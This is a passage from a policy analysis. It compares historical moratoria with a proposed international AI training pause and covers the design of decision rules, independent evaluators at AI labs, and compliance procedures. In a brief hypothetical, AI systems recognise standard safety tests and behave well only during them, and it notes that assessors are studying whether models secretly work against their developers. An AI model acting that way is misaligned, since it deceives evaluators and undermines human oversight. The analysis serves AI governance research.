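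That year the IWC's chairman proposed a package that would end the moratorium on a set date, confine commercial whaling to national waters for perhaps five years, and put observers on whaling ships where practical. Some governments objected to any link between adopting the inspection scheme and lifting the moratorium. Under their approach, the whaling countries would have accepted inspection without getting any whaling in return.

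In 2005 Japan put its own version of the scheme to a vote and won 23 of the 52 votes cast, but it needed 39. The working group declared an impasse in 2006, and the Commission planned no more formal work on the scheme. Morishita counts more than 40 meetings on the scheme.

Also in 2006, supporters of whaling passed a resolution, by one vote, calling the moratorium "no longer necessary". In 2018, opponents passed one reaffirming it by 40 votes to 27, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Neither resolution changed any catch limit. Because of the three-quarters rule, the moratorium survived a majority against it, and ending it would take an unusually large shift in membership.

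### Whether the target moved

Japan and its allies think their opponents changed the conditions after the scientists had met them. Morishita, a Japanese fisheries official who later chaired the IWC, writes that whenever the whaling countries accepted one condition, the other side proposed another. When Japan announced its withdrawal, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2018) complained that members had never properly considered changing the moratorium, despite their legal duty to do so by 1990.

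The UK Government took the opposite view in *The International Whaling Commission*, a paper from after the 2008 meeting. It argued that members had considered other catch limits at most meetings since 1990, because somebody kept proposing them. This dispute has no clear answer, because a duty to "consider" a change does not specify how seriously members must consider it. Britain also said the pause was meant to allow new regulations to be worked out and depleted whale populations to recover, and thought that neither had been achieved.

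Britain set a stricter test for recovery than the scientists did. It pointed out that no population had returned to its size before whaling, whereas the scientists' formula permits some hunting once a population reaches 54% of that size. Britain also wanted every member to accept the inspection scheme without objection, which would have given each member a veto. The paper begins with Britain's opposition to all whaling except limited hunting by aboriginal communities. Meeting the conditions would therefore remove an argument for the moratorium but not Britain's main reason for supporting it.

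The formula also drew a scientific objection. In *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, Taylor, of a group of independent marine scientists, replied to Hammond that adopting the formula would have been as political as rejecting it. He called the formula "well-nigh impenetrable to outside scientists", said many commissioners did not share its developers' confidence in it, and thought it might let whalers kill too many minke whales, the one species still abundant. He also thought the scientists had answered the wrong question, because under the convention the only question was how many whales people could safely kill.

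The record up to 1994 supports the view that science was never the only condition. The members had noted in 1992 that the formula needed further steps before use, and The Independent reported in its account of Hammond's resignation that they still had to debate inspectors and humane killing. The Japanese complaint is more convincing after 1994, because the list of demands grew and some governments would not promise to lift the moratorium even if whalers met them all. The two readings are probably true of different governments. Those that wanted a safe way to hunt whales could vote for the same paragraph in 1982 as those that wanted to end whaling altogether.

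The long pause in whaling was hardly a failure for the whales. Morishita himself quotes the IWC's finding that humpbacks were increasing by about 10% a year in several areas.

### How the whaling countries kept whaling

Norway, Japan, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected to the whaling moratorium in 1982, so it did not bind them. Norway kept its objection and set its own quota of 296 minke whales for 1993, including 136 for research. Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds, and then hunted whales under the convention's exemption for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme killed more whales than its scientific aims could justify.

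Iceland had not objected in 1982, so it left the IWC in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to paragraph 10(e). The reservation, as recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database, includes a promise not to allow commercial whaling before 2006, or after that while the talks on inspection were making progress. In effect, Iceland set its own condition and would decide for itself whether it was met. The talks reached an impasse in 2006, and Iceland resumed whaling that year. Some members refused to recognise the reservation. Iceland had argued in *Útskýring á fyrirvara* (2001), its legal defence of an earlier attempt to rejoin, that the IWC had no right to vote on its reservation, since any member could have escaped paragraph 10(e) by objecting.

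In 2010 the IWC's leaders tried to bring this whaling back under joint control. Under their proposal, the IWC would accept the existing hunts for ten years in exchange for much lower catches, and the moratorium would stay in the Schedule. Japan was willing to cut its annual quota from 935 whales to 200 by 2020, but said it could not accept a fixed date for ending its Antarctic programme. Morishita thinks the deal failed because opposing whaling did most governments no political harm at home, while a compromise would have brought them bad press. He was on one side of the argument, but the incentive he describes is plausible.

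Japan made a last attempt in 2018, with a package that would have set new catch limits and let a simple majority change the Schedule. The package lost by 41 votes to 27, according to The Maritime Executive's *IWC Rejects Japan's Commercial Whaling Bid* (2018). Japan left the convention on 30 June 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. It also stopped whaling in the Antarctic.

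Japan still uses the IWC's formula to calculate catch limits. In its *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020), the government promised to hunt only minke, Bryde's and sei whales, three species that the IWC's scientists had assessed as abundant. By 2024, it had also calculated limits for fin whales, according to the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Whaling Affairs* page. But because Japan has left the IWC, the IWC's members have no vote on these limits.

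In October 2026, there was another challenge to the moratorium at the IWC's meeting in Hobart, where Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling. Its supporters withdrew it on the meeting's last day, which left the moratorium in place, according to Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026).

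### Recombinant DNA: seven months

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some worried they might create a bacterium that spread cancer genes or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment voluntarily. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would put the DNA of animal viruses into them.

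Under the letter's terms, the pause would last until researchers either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate methods for preventing the new molecules from spreading. The pause could end quickly because either condition was enough, so nobody had to show that the experiments were harmless if laboratories could contain the molecules.

Nobody is known to have broken the pause. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists in the field, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with precautions that were stricter for experiments with a higher estimated risk. The riskier work would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments stayed off limits. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the plan into rules for the research it funded. It loosened them over the following years as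 experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated.

The scientists were somewhat optimistic about their second condition. Some at Asilomar expected to have suitably weakened bacteria within weeks, but the first strain was not approved until 1976. Until then, the rules held back the experiments that needed it, so the mistake delayed research without making it less safe.

The people who judged whether the condition was met also wanted to do the experiments, which helps to explain why everyone complied and why the pause was short. Critics complained at the time that the public had little say, and that the meeting focused on accidents and set aside the use of the technique for weapons.

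### Gain-of-function research: three years

Gain-of-function experiments give a virus new abilities, sometimes to learn how a pandemic might begin. In 2011 two teams showed they could make H5N1 bird flu pass through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in January 2012 to allow time for discussion, but it lasted a year.

The US government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu samples at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments that it could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily. The pause would last until the government adopted a new policy on such research after public deliberation.

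This condition was procedural, so a new policy would end the pause whether or not the experiments had become safer. A federal advisory board studied the question, a contractor wrote a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages, and the National Academies held two public meetings. The White House issued guidance in January 2017. In December the health department adopted a system for reviewing risky projects one at a time before funding them, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day.

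Disagreement over which research the pause covered caused problems before the condition for lifting it did. The pause first stopped 21 projects, and the NIH later let 10 of them resume. An agency head could also exempt work that public health or national security urgently required. Privately funded research could continue throughout, as could research in other countries that received no American money.

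The argument continued after a policy was adopted. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials replaced the existing rules with a new policy, and gave them 120 days to do so.

### Radioactive waste at sea: ten years, then a ban

The 1972 London Convention on dumping at sea banned the disposal of highly radioactive waste but allowed countries to dump waste that was less radioactive if they had a permit. Britain and a few other European countries regularly dropped drums of this waste into the Atlantic. In 1983 the Pacific island states of Kiribati and Nauru proposed a complete ban. The members instead voted 19 to 6, with 5 abstentions, to suspend all dumping of radioactive waste until experts had reviewed its safety.

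The resolution was not legally binding. Britain voted against it and still planned to dump waste that summer. British seamen's and transport workers' unions refused to handle the cargo, so it stayed on land.

The experts reported in 1985 that they had found no scientific or technical grounds for treating disposal at sea differently from the alternatives, as long as it met the usual standards of radiation protection. After seeing this result, the members extended the suspension with no end date and set a much harder test than the first. They asked for a broader study of political, legal, economic and social questions, and of whether anyone could prove that dumping would not harm people or significantly damage the sea.

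A second panel worked until 1993. By then a Russian government report had changed the politics by revealing that the Soviet Union had secretly dumped radioactive waste, including nuclear reactors, for decades and had continued during the suspension. In November 1993 the members voted 37 to 0, with 5 abstentions, for a permanent ban. Russia opted out until 2005. The ban requires a new scientific review every 25 years, but the members do not have to act on its findings.

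### The four cases together

| Moratorium | Condition | Judge | If nobody agreed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial whaling, from 1986 | Assess the stocks and consider new limits by 1990; later, agree on inspection too | IWC members, by three-quarters vote | Catch limits stayed at zero | Still in force; Norway, Iceland and Japan opted out or left |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975 | Evaluate the hazards better, or find ways to contain them | Scientists in the field | Unclear, since the pause was voluntary | Safety rules replaced it |
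| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–2017 | Finish a deliberation and adopt a policy | The US government | Funding stayed frozen | Case-by-case review replaced it |
| Radioactive waste at sea, 1983–1993 | Finish a safety review; later, a wider one | Members of the London Convention | The suspension continued from 1985 | A permanent ban replaced it |

Finke's finding largely holds for these moratoria. Unlike the surveyed treaties, they made their end depend on a piece of work, but three of them never specified what the work had to show. The scientists on the whaling and dumping panels could finish their reports and still not know whether they had met the condition. Berg's letter came closest to naming a result, but the scientists at Asilomar still had to decide what counted as "adequate" containment.

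The two American pauses ended because the people in charge wanted the research to continue under better rules. In the two international cases, many governments with a vote did not want the activity to resume and had little to gain from it. Four cases are too few to prove that these preferences decided the outcomes, and the two groups also differ in size and legal form. But this explanation fits the details better than the quality of the science does. The whale formula was more thorough than anything available at Asilomar, yet the whaling moratorium stayed in place.

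### What carries over to an AI pause

An AI agreement that required only a "comprehensive assessment" of safety research after five years would repeat the weakness of paragraph 10(e). The drafters could attach a consequence to the assessment, for example that the training limit rises tenfold 90 days after the expert council finds that researchers have met the listed tests, unless the parties vote to stop it. The council would still have to interpret the tests, but deadlock among the parties would not keep the old limit in place.

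Negotiators could also ask each government, before it signs, which findings would persuade it to resume. A government that cannot name any wants a ban, and its partners should know that when they sign.

The whaling case also suggests designing the post-pause inspection system early. The IWC began work on its own in 1994, when members already knew that an agreement on inspectors could reopen the hunt, so every question about ships and DNA became a way to speed up or delay whaling. For an AI pause, the equivalent would be rules for supervising training runs above the pause's limit. States could test those rules on smaller runs while larger ones remained illegal.

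Opting out of an AI pause would do far more damage than opting out of the whaling moratorium did. Norway's hunt took a few hundred whales from one fairly abundant species, and the moratorium still protected the others. If a leading AI power exempted itself from a training limit, its models could endanger every country that complied, and most of those countries would probably stop complying. So an AI agreement can't rely on the objections and reservations that the IWC used for decades to keep unhappy members from leaving.

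The number of parties also matters. At the IWC's 2018 vote, 18 of the 68 governments voting yes or no could have blocked a change. In an agreement between the United States and China that needs both votes, either government could block a change alone. But two governments can make a private bargain more easily than the IWC's 89 can, and neither has to worry about new members joining to change the outcome of a vote.

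By the time of the British paper, whale watching earned more than whaling, so a government could support the moratorium indefinitely at almost no cost. Few governments could give up advanced AI so easily. Parties to an AI pause would therefore be less likely to let it continue for 40 years out of indifference, and more likely to cheat or leave before the condition was met.

AI differs from these cases most in speed. Whale stocks recovered during the eight years scientists took to write their formula, so the problem became smaller as they worked. If the computation needed for a given AI capability kept falling threefold a year, it would fall about 6,600-fold in eight years, and an unchanged limit on computation would stop restraining much long before the test was ready. Asilomar took seven months, which is closer to the pace AI would require, but the biologists there could fall back on containment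 they mostly knew how to build.

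## Who decides that a condition has been met

The biologists at Asilomar judged for themselves whether their experiments could resume, and most of the work restarted under new rules. The whaling moratorium is still in force, and ending it takes three-quarters of the votes in a commission where many members oppose whaling. An AI pause could likewise end early or late under the same written condition, depending on who decides whether it has been met.

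Drafters have six main kinds of judge to choose from.

| Judge | Who appoints it | Evidence it sees | Who can overrule it | What a disappointed party can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each state for itself | Its own government | Its own intelligence, and whatever others must disclose | Nobody | Protest, respond in kind or leave |
| Leading powers, by consensus | Each power sends a delegate | What the powers and the inspectors share | Nobody | Bargain with the power that blocked the decision |
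| A majority of members | Each member sends a delegate | Expert reports and members' submissions | A later vote | Win over other members, opt out if the treaty allows it, or leave |
| A technical body | Usually a council of members | Declarations and inspection results | Usually the same council | Appeal to the council |
| An independent expert panel | The parties | What developers and governments disclose | The parties, if its findings are only advice | Ask for a new review or reject the advice |
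| A court | The parties or the United Nations | What the two sides submit | The parties, by changing the treaty | Comply or defy the ruling |

Most real arrangements combine two of these. In the whaling commission, scientists assessed the stocks and governments voted on the catch limits.

### Leaving each state to judge

The American–Russian nuclear treaties, including New START, left each government to judge whether the other was complying, as Scher and colleagues point out. This can work for a limit, because each side can respond to what it sees, but it works badly for a condition that ends the pause. If each state may decide alone that AI has become safe enough, the pause lasts only until the less cautious government is satisfied, and the other must then follow or fall behind. Letting each state judge a condition that starts the pause would make it the judge of its own threshold, as Anthropic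 is.

The advantage of letting each government decide for itself is that it can act on intelligence it would never show to an international panel, and it doesn't have to accept a foreigner's view of how much risk its citizens should bear.

### The council and the technical body in the MIRI draft

In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council of the United States and China makes the final decision. Its members also fund the organisation's regular budget, and the council appoints a Director-General to run the technical body.

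Either government can block a change to the training limit without giving a reason, and the Director-General can only propose it again. An ordinary proposal takes effect if neither government objects, but an emergency reduction lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A government that wants the old limit back can therefore let the 30 days run out instead of publicly vetoing the reduction.

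The draft gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions but doesn't specify whether a member can use it during the 30 days. If so, the United States or China could end the emergency limit at any time. The draft also doesn't specify whether the Director-General may impose the same change again on the 31st day.

The veto is most troubling when the technical body orders a halt to a training run because the model shows worrying abilities. Read literally, the draft would let the United States and China each cancel an order to stop a run by one of its own companies. The drafters could prevent this by keeping a halt in force until both governments agree to lift it.

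The Director-General serves a four-year term and can serve a second only if both governments agree, so if she wants to be reappointed, she has a reason to avoid offending either. A single, longer term would remove that incentive. The council can recall her, but only by consensus, so either government can block her dismissal.

If the two governments can't agree on a successor, the post could stay empty. This has happened at the World Trade Organization, whose members choose the judges of its appeals body by consensus. Those judges also serve four-year terms that can be renewed once. The United States began blocking appointments during the 2010s, and since December 2019 the body has had too few judges to hear an appeal.

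Countries outside the council have little say. The technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China. The council may invite other parties to its debates and show them sensitive information, and any party may suggest amendments, which the council can ignore. Britain and India, for example, would have no vote on when the pause ends. If either objected to the council's decision, it could leave, but it would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large clusters of AI chips.

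Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects where power over AI lies, and that a small council can change the rules faster. They modelled the council on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. But that board has 35 members and can decide by vote, so no single government can block it. In a council of two that needs consensus, either government can block a decision, so the process is closer to a permanent negotiation than to a ruling by a judge.

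### Expert panels and a binding vote: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, leaves assessment to experts and decisions to governments. At least every four years, member governments review the limits using reports from expert panels on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and its costs. Only the governments can change a limit, which they do at their annual meeting through a procedure called adjustment.

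A government that wants an adjustment must have its proposal sent to the members six months before the meeting. The members must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority of those voting, which must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The new limit then binds every member, including those that voted against it, without ratification by any parliament. It normally takes effect six months after the members receive formal notice.

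The procedure let members change the limits as quickly as the evidence changed. In 1987 they agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century. In 1990 they decided to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the industrialised countries' deadline forward to 1996. The members have adopted their adjustments by consensus, but each government knew during the talks that it could be outvoted, which presumably made blocking a change less attractive.

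Adjustments cover only chemicals that the treaty already controls. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Under the same division, countries in an AI agreement could vote to lower the training limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, but a new limit on running existing models would need everyone's signature.

Members of the Montreal Protocol can't opt out of an adjustment they oppose, the way Norway opted out of the whaling moratorium. A member that has been bound for four years can leave the treaty on a year's notice. It may also resist the adjustment at home, where courts may not enforce it. In 2006 an American appeals court held that the members' decision on exemptions for a pesticide was not law that US courts could enforce, partly because of constitutional doubts about letting an international body make American law. The case did not concern an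 adjustment, but a vote that raised or lowered an AI limit would be open to the same challenge.

The voting rule is hard to transfer to AI because one country matters so much on each side. In Finke's imagined agreement between China and the 32 members of NATO, a two-thirds majority is 22 states, so NATO could end or prolong the pause against China's wishes, and China would not sign such an agreement. Requiring a majority in each of two groups would protect China, but if China were the only member of its group, it would have a veto, as in the MIRI draft. If ten friendly states joined its group, they could in principle outvote China, which would probably object to that too.

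Another difference is that the ozone treaty's members mostly voted to tighten limits on chemicals for which substitutes were becoming available, while the hardest vote under an AI pause would be over loosening a limit. The parties could make limits easier to tighten than to loosen, for example by requiring a simple majority to lower the training limit and two-thirds to raise it.

### Technical bodies, expert panels and courts

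The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tied sanctions relief to the findings of a technical body, the IAEA. The United States and the European Union lifted many of their sanctions on 16 January 2016, the day the IAEA reported that Iran had taken the agreed first steps. These included removing about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, which inspectors could count.

The deal also promised further relief after eight years, or earlier if the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. The agency could conclude this only if it was satisfied that Iran was hiding nothing, and it had not done so when the eight years ended in October 2023. European governments then kept their remaining sanctions, saying that Iran had broken the deal. An AI agreement could also lift restrictions on a set date or after a technical finding, whichever comes first, but the Iran example suggests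 that a technical body will confirm a list of completed steps much sooner than it will vouch that no danger remains.

Some domestic AI rules already leave technical decisions to officials. Scholefield and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act lets the EU AI Office revise its computation threshold, and that President Biden's 2023 executive order gave the Secretary of Commerce the equivalent power. A government can delegate this way because it can dismiss or overrule the official. Treaty proposals tend to leave these decisions to the member states. Under Miotti and Wasil's proposal, the members would meet at least once a year to review the threshold. But Heim and Koessler think computation thresholds may need revision as often as every couple of months, which a yearly conference can't do.

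Scholefield and colleagues want a network of AI safety institutes to judge models. They list Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada as having such institutes or similar bodies. China isn't on the list, so it would probably want a recognised institute of its own before accepting the network's verdicts. Each institute belongs to a government, and the network would need a voting rule in case the American and Chinese institutes disagreed about a model.

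Governments would have less influence over an independent panel, but Finke expects states to see a binding expert council as a limit on their sovereignty, which would make them less likely to sign.

The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) decides whether to declare an international health emergency after hearing from a committee of outside specialists, but doesn't have to follow their advice. In July 2022 he declared one over mpox, although nine members of the committee opposed it and only six favoured it. This arrangement suits a condition for starting a pause, because a divided panel can't delay the response. But a WHO emergency mainly brings recommendations that governments are free to ignore. They would be much less willing to let one official stop their AI industry against the advice of most of the experts.

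Courts are independent but slow. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice over Antarctic whaling in May 2010 and won in March 2014. If the computation needed for a given AI capability fell threefold each year, it would fall more than sixtyfold in that time. Japan obeyed the ruling by ending the whaling programme, but then started a new one and stopped accepting the court's jurisdiction over disputes about living resources at sea.

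Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so an AI agreement would have to grant it specifically. Enforcement of the court's rulings could go to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto. Judges would have no special ability to tell whether an AI system is safe. They could more usefully rule on procedure, such as whether a panel held the vote the treaty requires, heard both sides and excluded members with a conflict of interest. Arbitrators the parties had chosen in advance might do this within weeks.

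### How voting rules change the errors

Suppose the parties agree on three assessors, who each examine the evidence and vote on whether larger training runs are safe. Each assessor wrongly certifies unsafe runs 10% of the time and wrongly refuses to certify safe ones 20% of the time. For now, assume their mistakes are independent.

If ending the pause takes all three votes, an unsafe release requires three simultaneous mistakes:

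0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

A safe release requires all three to get it right, so the chance of a wrong refusal is

1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 48.8%

Under majority rule, an unsafe release happens if exactly two assessors are wrong, which can occur in three ways, or if all three are:

3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2.8%

The last column of the table assumes that the runs are actually safe in only one in five reviews, which seems plausible early in a pause.

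| Votes needed to end the pause | Wrongly released, if unsafe | Wrongly refused, if safe | Share of releases that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of three | 0.1% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 10.4% | 11% |
| One of three | 27.1% | 0.8% | 52% |

If any single assessor can end the pause, more than half of the decisions to end it are mistakes, even though each assessor is right most of the time. A state that is allowed to pick the most favourable of three opinions in effect uses this rule.

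Unanimity refuses nearly half of the safe cases, but the assessors can meet again. If their errors were independent from one review to the next, safe runs would pass after about two reviews on average, so with reviews every six months the typical delay would be modest. Repeated reviews also give unsafe runs more chances to pass. Over ten reviews, an unsafe run would have a 25% chance of being released under majority rule, compared with 1% under unanimity. An agreement that allows frequent reviews therefore needs a stricter voting rule than one that allows a single review.

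These figures depend heavily on assessors making their errors independently. Real assessors would use many of the same tests, rely on the same data from developers, and have trained in the same small field. Suppose that in half of all reviews this overlap leads them to the same verdict, right or wrong, and that in the other half they err independently.

| Votes needed to end the pause | Wrongly released, if unsafe | Wrongly refused, if safe |
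|---|---|---|
| Three of three | 5% | 34% |
| Two of three | 6% | 15% |
| One of three | 19% | 10% |

The danger under unanimity is now fifty times as high, which makes unanimity barely safer than majority rule. If the assessors always reached the same verdict, every rule would have the same error rates as a single assessor, 10% and 20%.

Adding assessors doesn't help against a weakness they all share. Suppose 5% of unsafe systems can fool every assessor, perhaps because these systems recognise the standard tests and behave well during them. Then no number of assessors can bring the share of unsafe systems wrongly released below 5%. The parties would gain more by giving three assessors different evidence. One could study the system's internal workings, another its training records and a third its behaviour in ordinary use.

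The assessors may also be partisan. If State B appoints one who always refuses, a unanimity rule makes the pause permanent. If State A also appoints one who always certifies, the two cancel out under majority rule and the third assessor decides alone, with the error rates of a single person. The states would then fight mainly over that third appointment. Commercial arbitration has a similar problem, and often solves it by having the two sides' arbitrators choose the chair, with an outside institution choosing if they cannot agree.

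### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Assessors can judge only as well as their evidence allows, whatever the voting rule. Since autumn 2026, two leading AI companies have let outside evaluators work in their offices, which gives some idea of what access and independence could mean in practice.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. It said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets such as training methods. Evaluators can see this material and tell the public what they conclude from it.

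METR's team at Anthropic has six members, with company computers and desks. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reported that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. METR will publish its assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

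This is a clear improvement on the terms of METR's earlier review, under which Anthropic could have blocked publication. METR is also allowed to disclose that Anthropic has removed something, and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. In its November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

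Full access did not produce certainty either. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. A rival government would therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Bot Mutiny reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on that study. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but used free access to the company's models, mostly to analyse data.

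By Anthropic's own standard, an evaluator should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR still isn't independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR is too small for the job, and objects that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants.

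Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms. Giving up the veto answers part of the complaint, but METR still works there because Anthropic allows it to. The objection about social ties is harder to answer, because few people outside the industry's social circle know enough to do the work. Drafters could require assessors to disclose such ties and keep them off cases involving friends or recent colleagues.

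METR also cannot make a company stop. When METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed an early warning threshold, it could publish that opinion, but Anthropic still decided whether the threshold had been crossed and what to do about it.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI made narrower agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. The assessors can see some of the material OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and copies of a model saved during training, but each gets only what its assignment requires.

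| Assessor | What it examines | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward); a second study of monitoring is planned | Its own findings, within the agreed terms |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Its view of the tests' scope and quality |
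| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Some lessons; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo has the most detailed public terms. It is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

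If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo calls this right to describe the conditions of its work "meta-transparency". Readers still don't learn the missing fact, but they can tell that the investigation was restricted. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. In a treaty, even a short delay could matter if the council had to vote in the meantime.

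Apollo argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished model misses a lot. A dangerous model may do harm inside the company long before its release, and the risk also depends on how the company monitors and controls the model. Under a treaty, a judge who sees only the finished model could therefore approve it after the most dangerous period had passed.

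Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stay of only six weeks. Goodfire, by contrast, will mainly help OpenAI improve its models. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its help may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a rival government would not accept a supplier and possible takeover target as a neutral judge.

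Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Several safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees, although he welcomes the programme and thinks well of the organisations OpenAI chose. OpenAI decided which training run METR would examine first, while METR sets its own priorities within that run. A company with something to hide could offer complete access to a run that doesn't reveal it. Treaty assessors should therefore choose the runs themselves, from a full list.

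### If the assessed party were a state

Under a treaty, the competitors from whom Anthropic now hides its evidence would be among the readers of an assessment. They would have little reason to believe a verdict without seeing the evidence, but the evidence might show them how to build the model. The MIRI draft requires full disclosure to both governments, which would give companies and intelligence agencies a strong reason to tell the technical body as little as possible.

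During the 1990s the United States, Russia and the IAEA faced a similar problem. They wanted inspectors to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from weapons without learning the weapon's design. They developed an "information barrier", a system that measured the contents but showed inspectors only a green or red light. The governments never used the system, but they showed that rivals could work on such a device together.

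An AI version might run a jointly written test on a model inside a sealed facility and report only whether it passed. Both sides would first need to inspect the machinery and confirm that the model inside was the one in use. This would suit precise conditions, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers. It would help much less with a condition like "adequate progress in safety", because investigators could not follow up a surprising result, as METR's staff can at Anthropic.

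The assessors' nationality would also matter more. Beijing is unlikely to accept a verdict on American models from METR, an American organization, and Washington would resist letting Chinese evaluators work in Anthropic's offices. Mixed teams are the obvious answer, but a state may still object to particular people. In September 2023, Iran barred about a third of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors assigned to the country, using its right under its safeguards agreement to refuse inspectors. An AI agreement could let each state reject a limited number of assessors but not choose their replacements.

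A state can also put far more pressure on witnesses than a company can. OpenAI can refuse to confirm what an employee told Apollo, but a government can classify the information and imprison the employee. The MIRI draft would require parties to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. That might help someone who could leave the country, but a researcher with family at home would still risk a great deal.

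Finally, a government can legally force a company to give assessors access, though governments have so far mostly left this to voluntary agreements. No authority can force the United States or China to give access, so both would have to agree to the assessors' access, budget and right to publish for the whole pause. A government that could renegotiate these terms each year could end the assessment as soon as it expected an unfavourable result.

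## Disputes over compliance and withdrawal

Assessors can only judge what they are allowed to see. A government that suspects another of cheating needs inspectors to enter the suspected facility, but the accused government may refuse them or leave the agreement. The MIRI draft has rules for both situations.

### An accusation under the MIRI draft

Suppose American satellites find an undeclared building in China that draws enough electricity for 10,000 H100s. Washington suspects an illegal training run. Beijing says the building holds ordinary computers for weather forecasting. Under the draft, the dispute would go through five steps:

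1. The United States notifies China of its concern and informs the Director-General and the Executive Council.
2. China acknowledges the notice within 36 hours and explains the building within five days.
3. If Washington is not satisfied, it asks the council for help. The council shares what it knows, and can have the technical body collect documents and hold closed meetings.
4. The council may order a challenge inspection, which is an inspection of a suspected site at another party's request. China must open the building within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch it and search anyone who leaves.
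5. If the council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make China give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". These include hacking, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres.

The draft sets deadlines for the accused government but none for the council. Even if the council decided instantly, inspectors might not enter until six days after the complaint. In that time, 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the legal limit, so an illegal run could finish before they arrived. The procedure is fast enough for larger violations, since a run of 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 H100s would take nearly ten months.

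A bigger problem is that steps 4 and 5 both need consensus on a council made up of the United States and China. China could veto an inspection of its own building or a finding that it had broken the agreement, while Brazil could veto neither in its own case. The procedure is therefore weakest against the two countries most able to build dangerous AI.

The draft partly makes up for this by letting the United States and China run their own intelligence operations and see everything the technical body collects. It also allows any party to take protective action on "credible evidence" without the council's approval. If China vetoed an inspection, the United States could therefore bomb the building as a last resort without breaching the agreement. The council would review the attack afterwards, but the United States could veto any finding that it was unjustified. The draft asks parties not to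 treat such an attack as aggression, but China would be very unlikely to comply.

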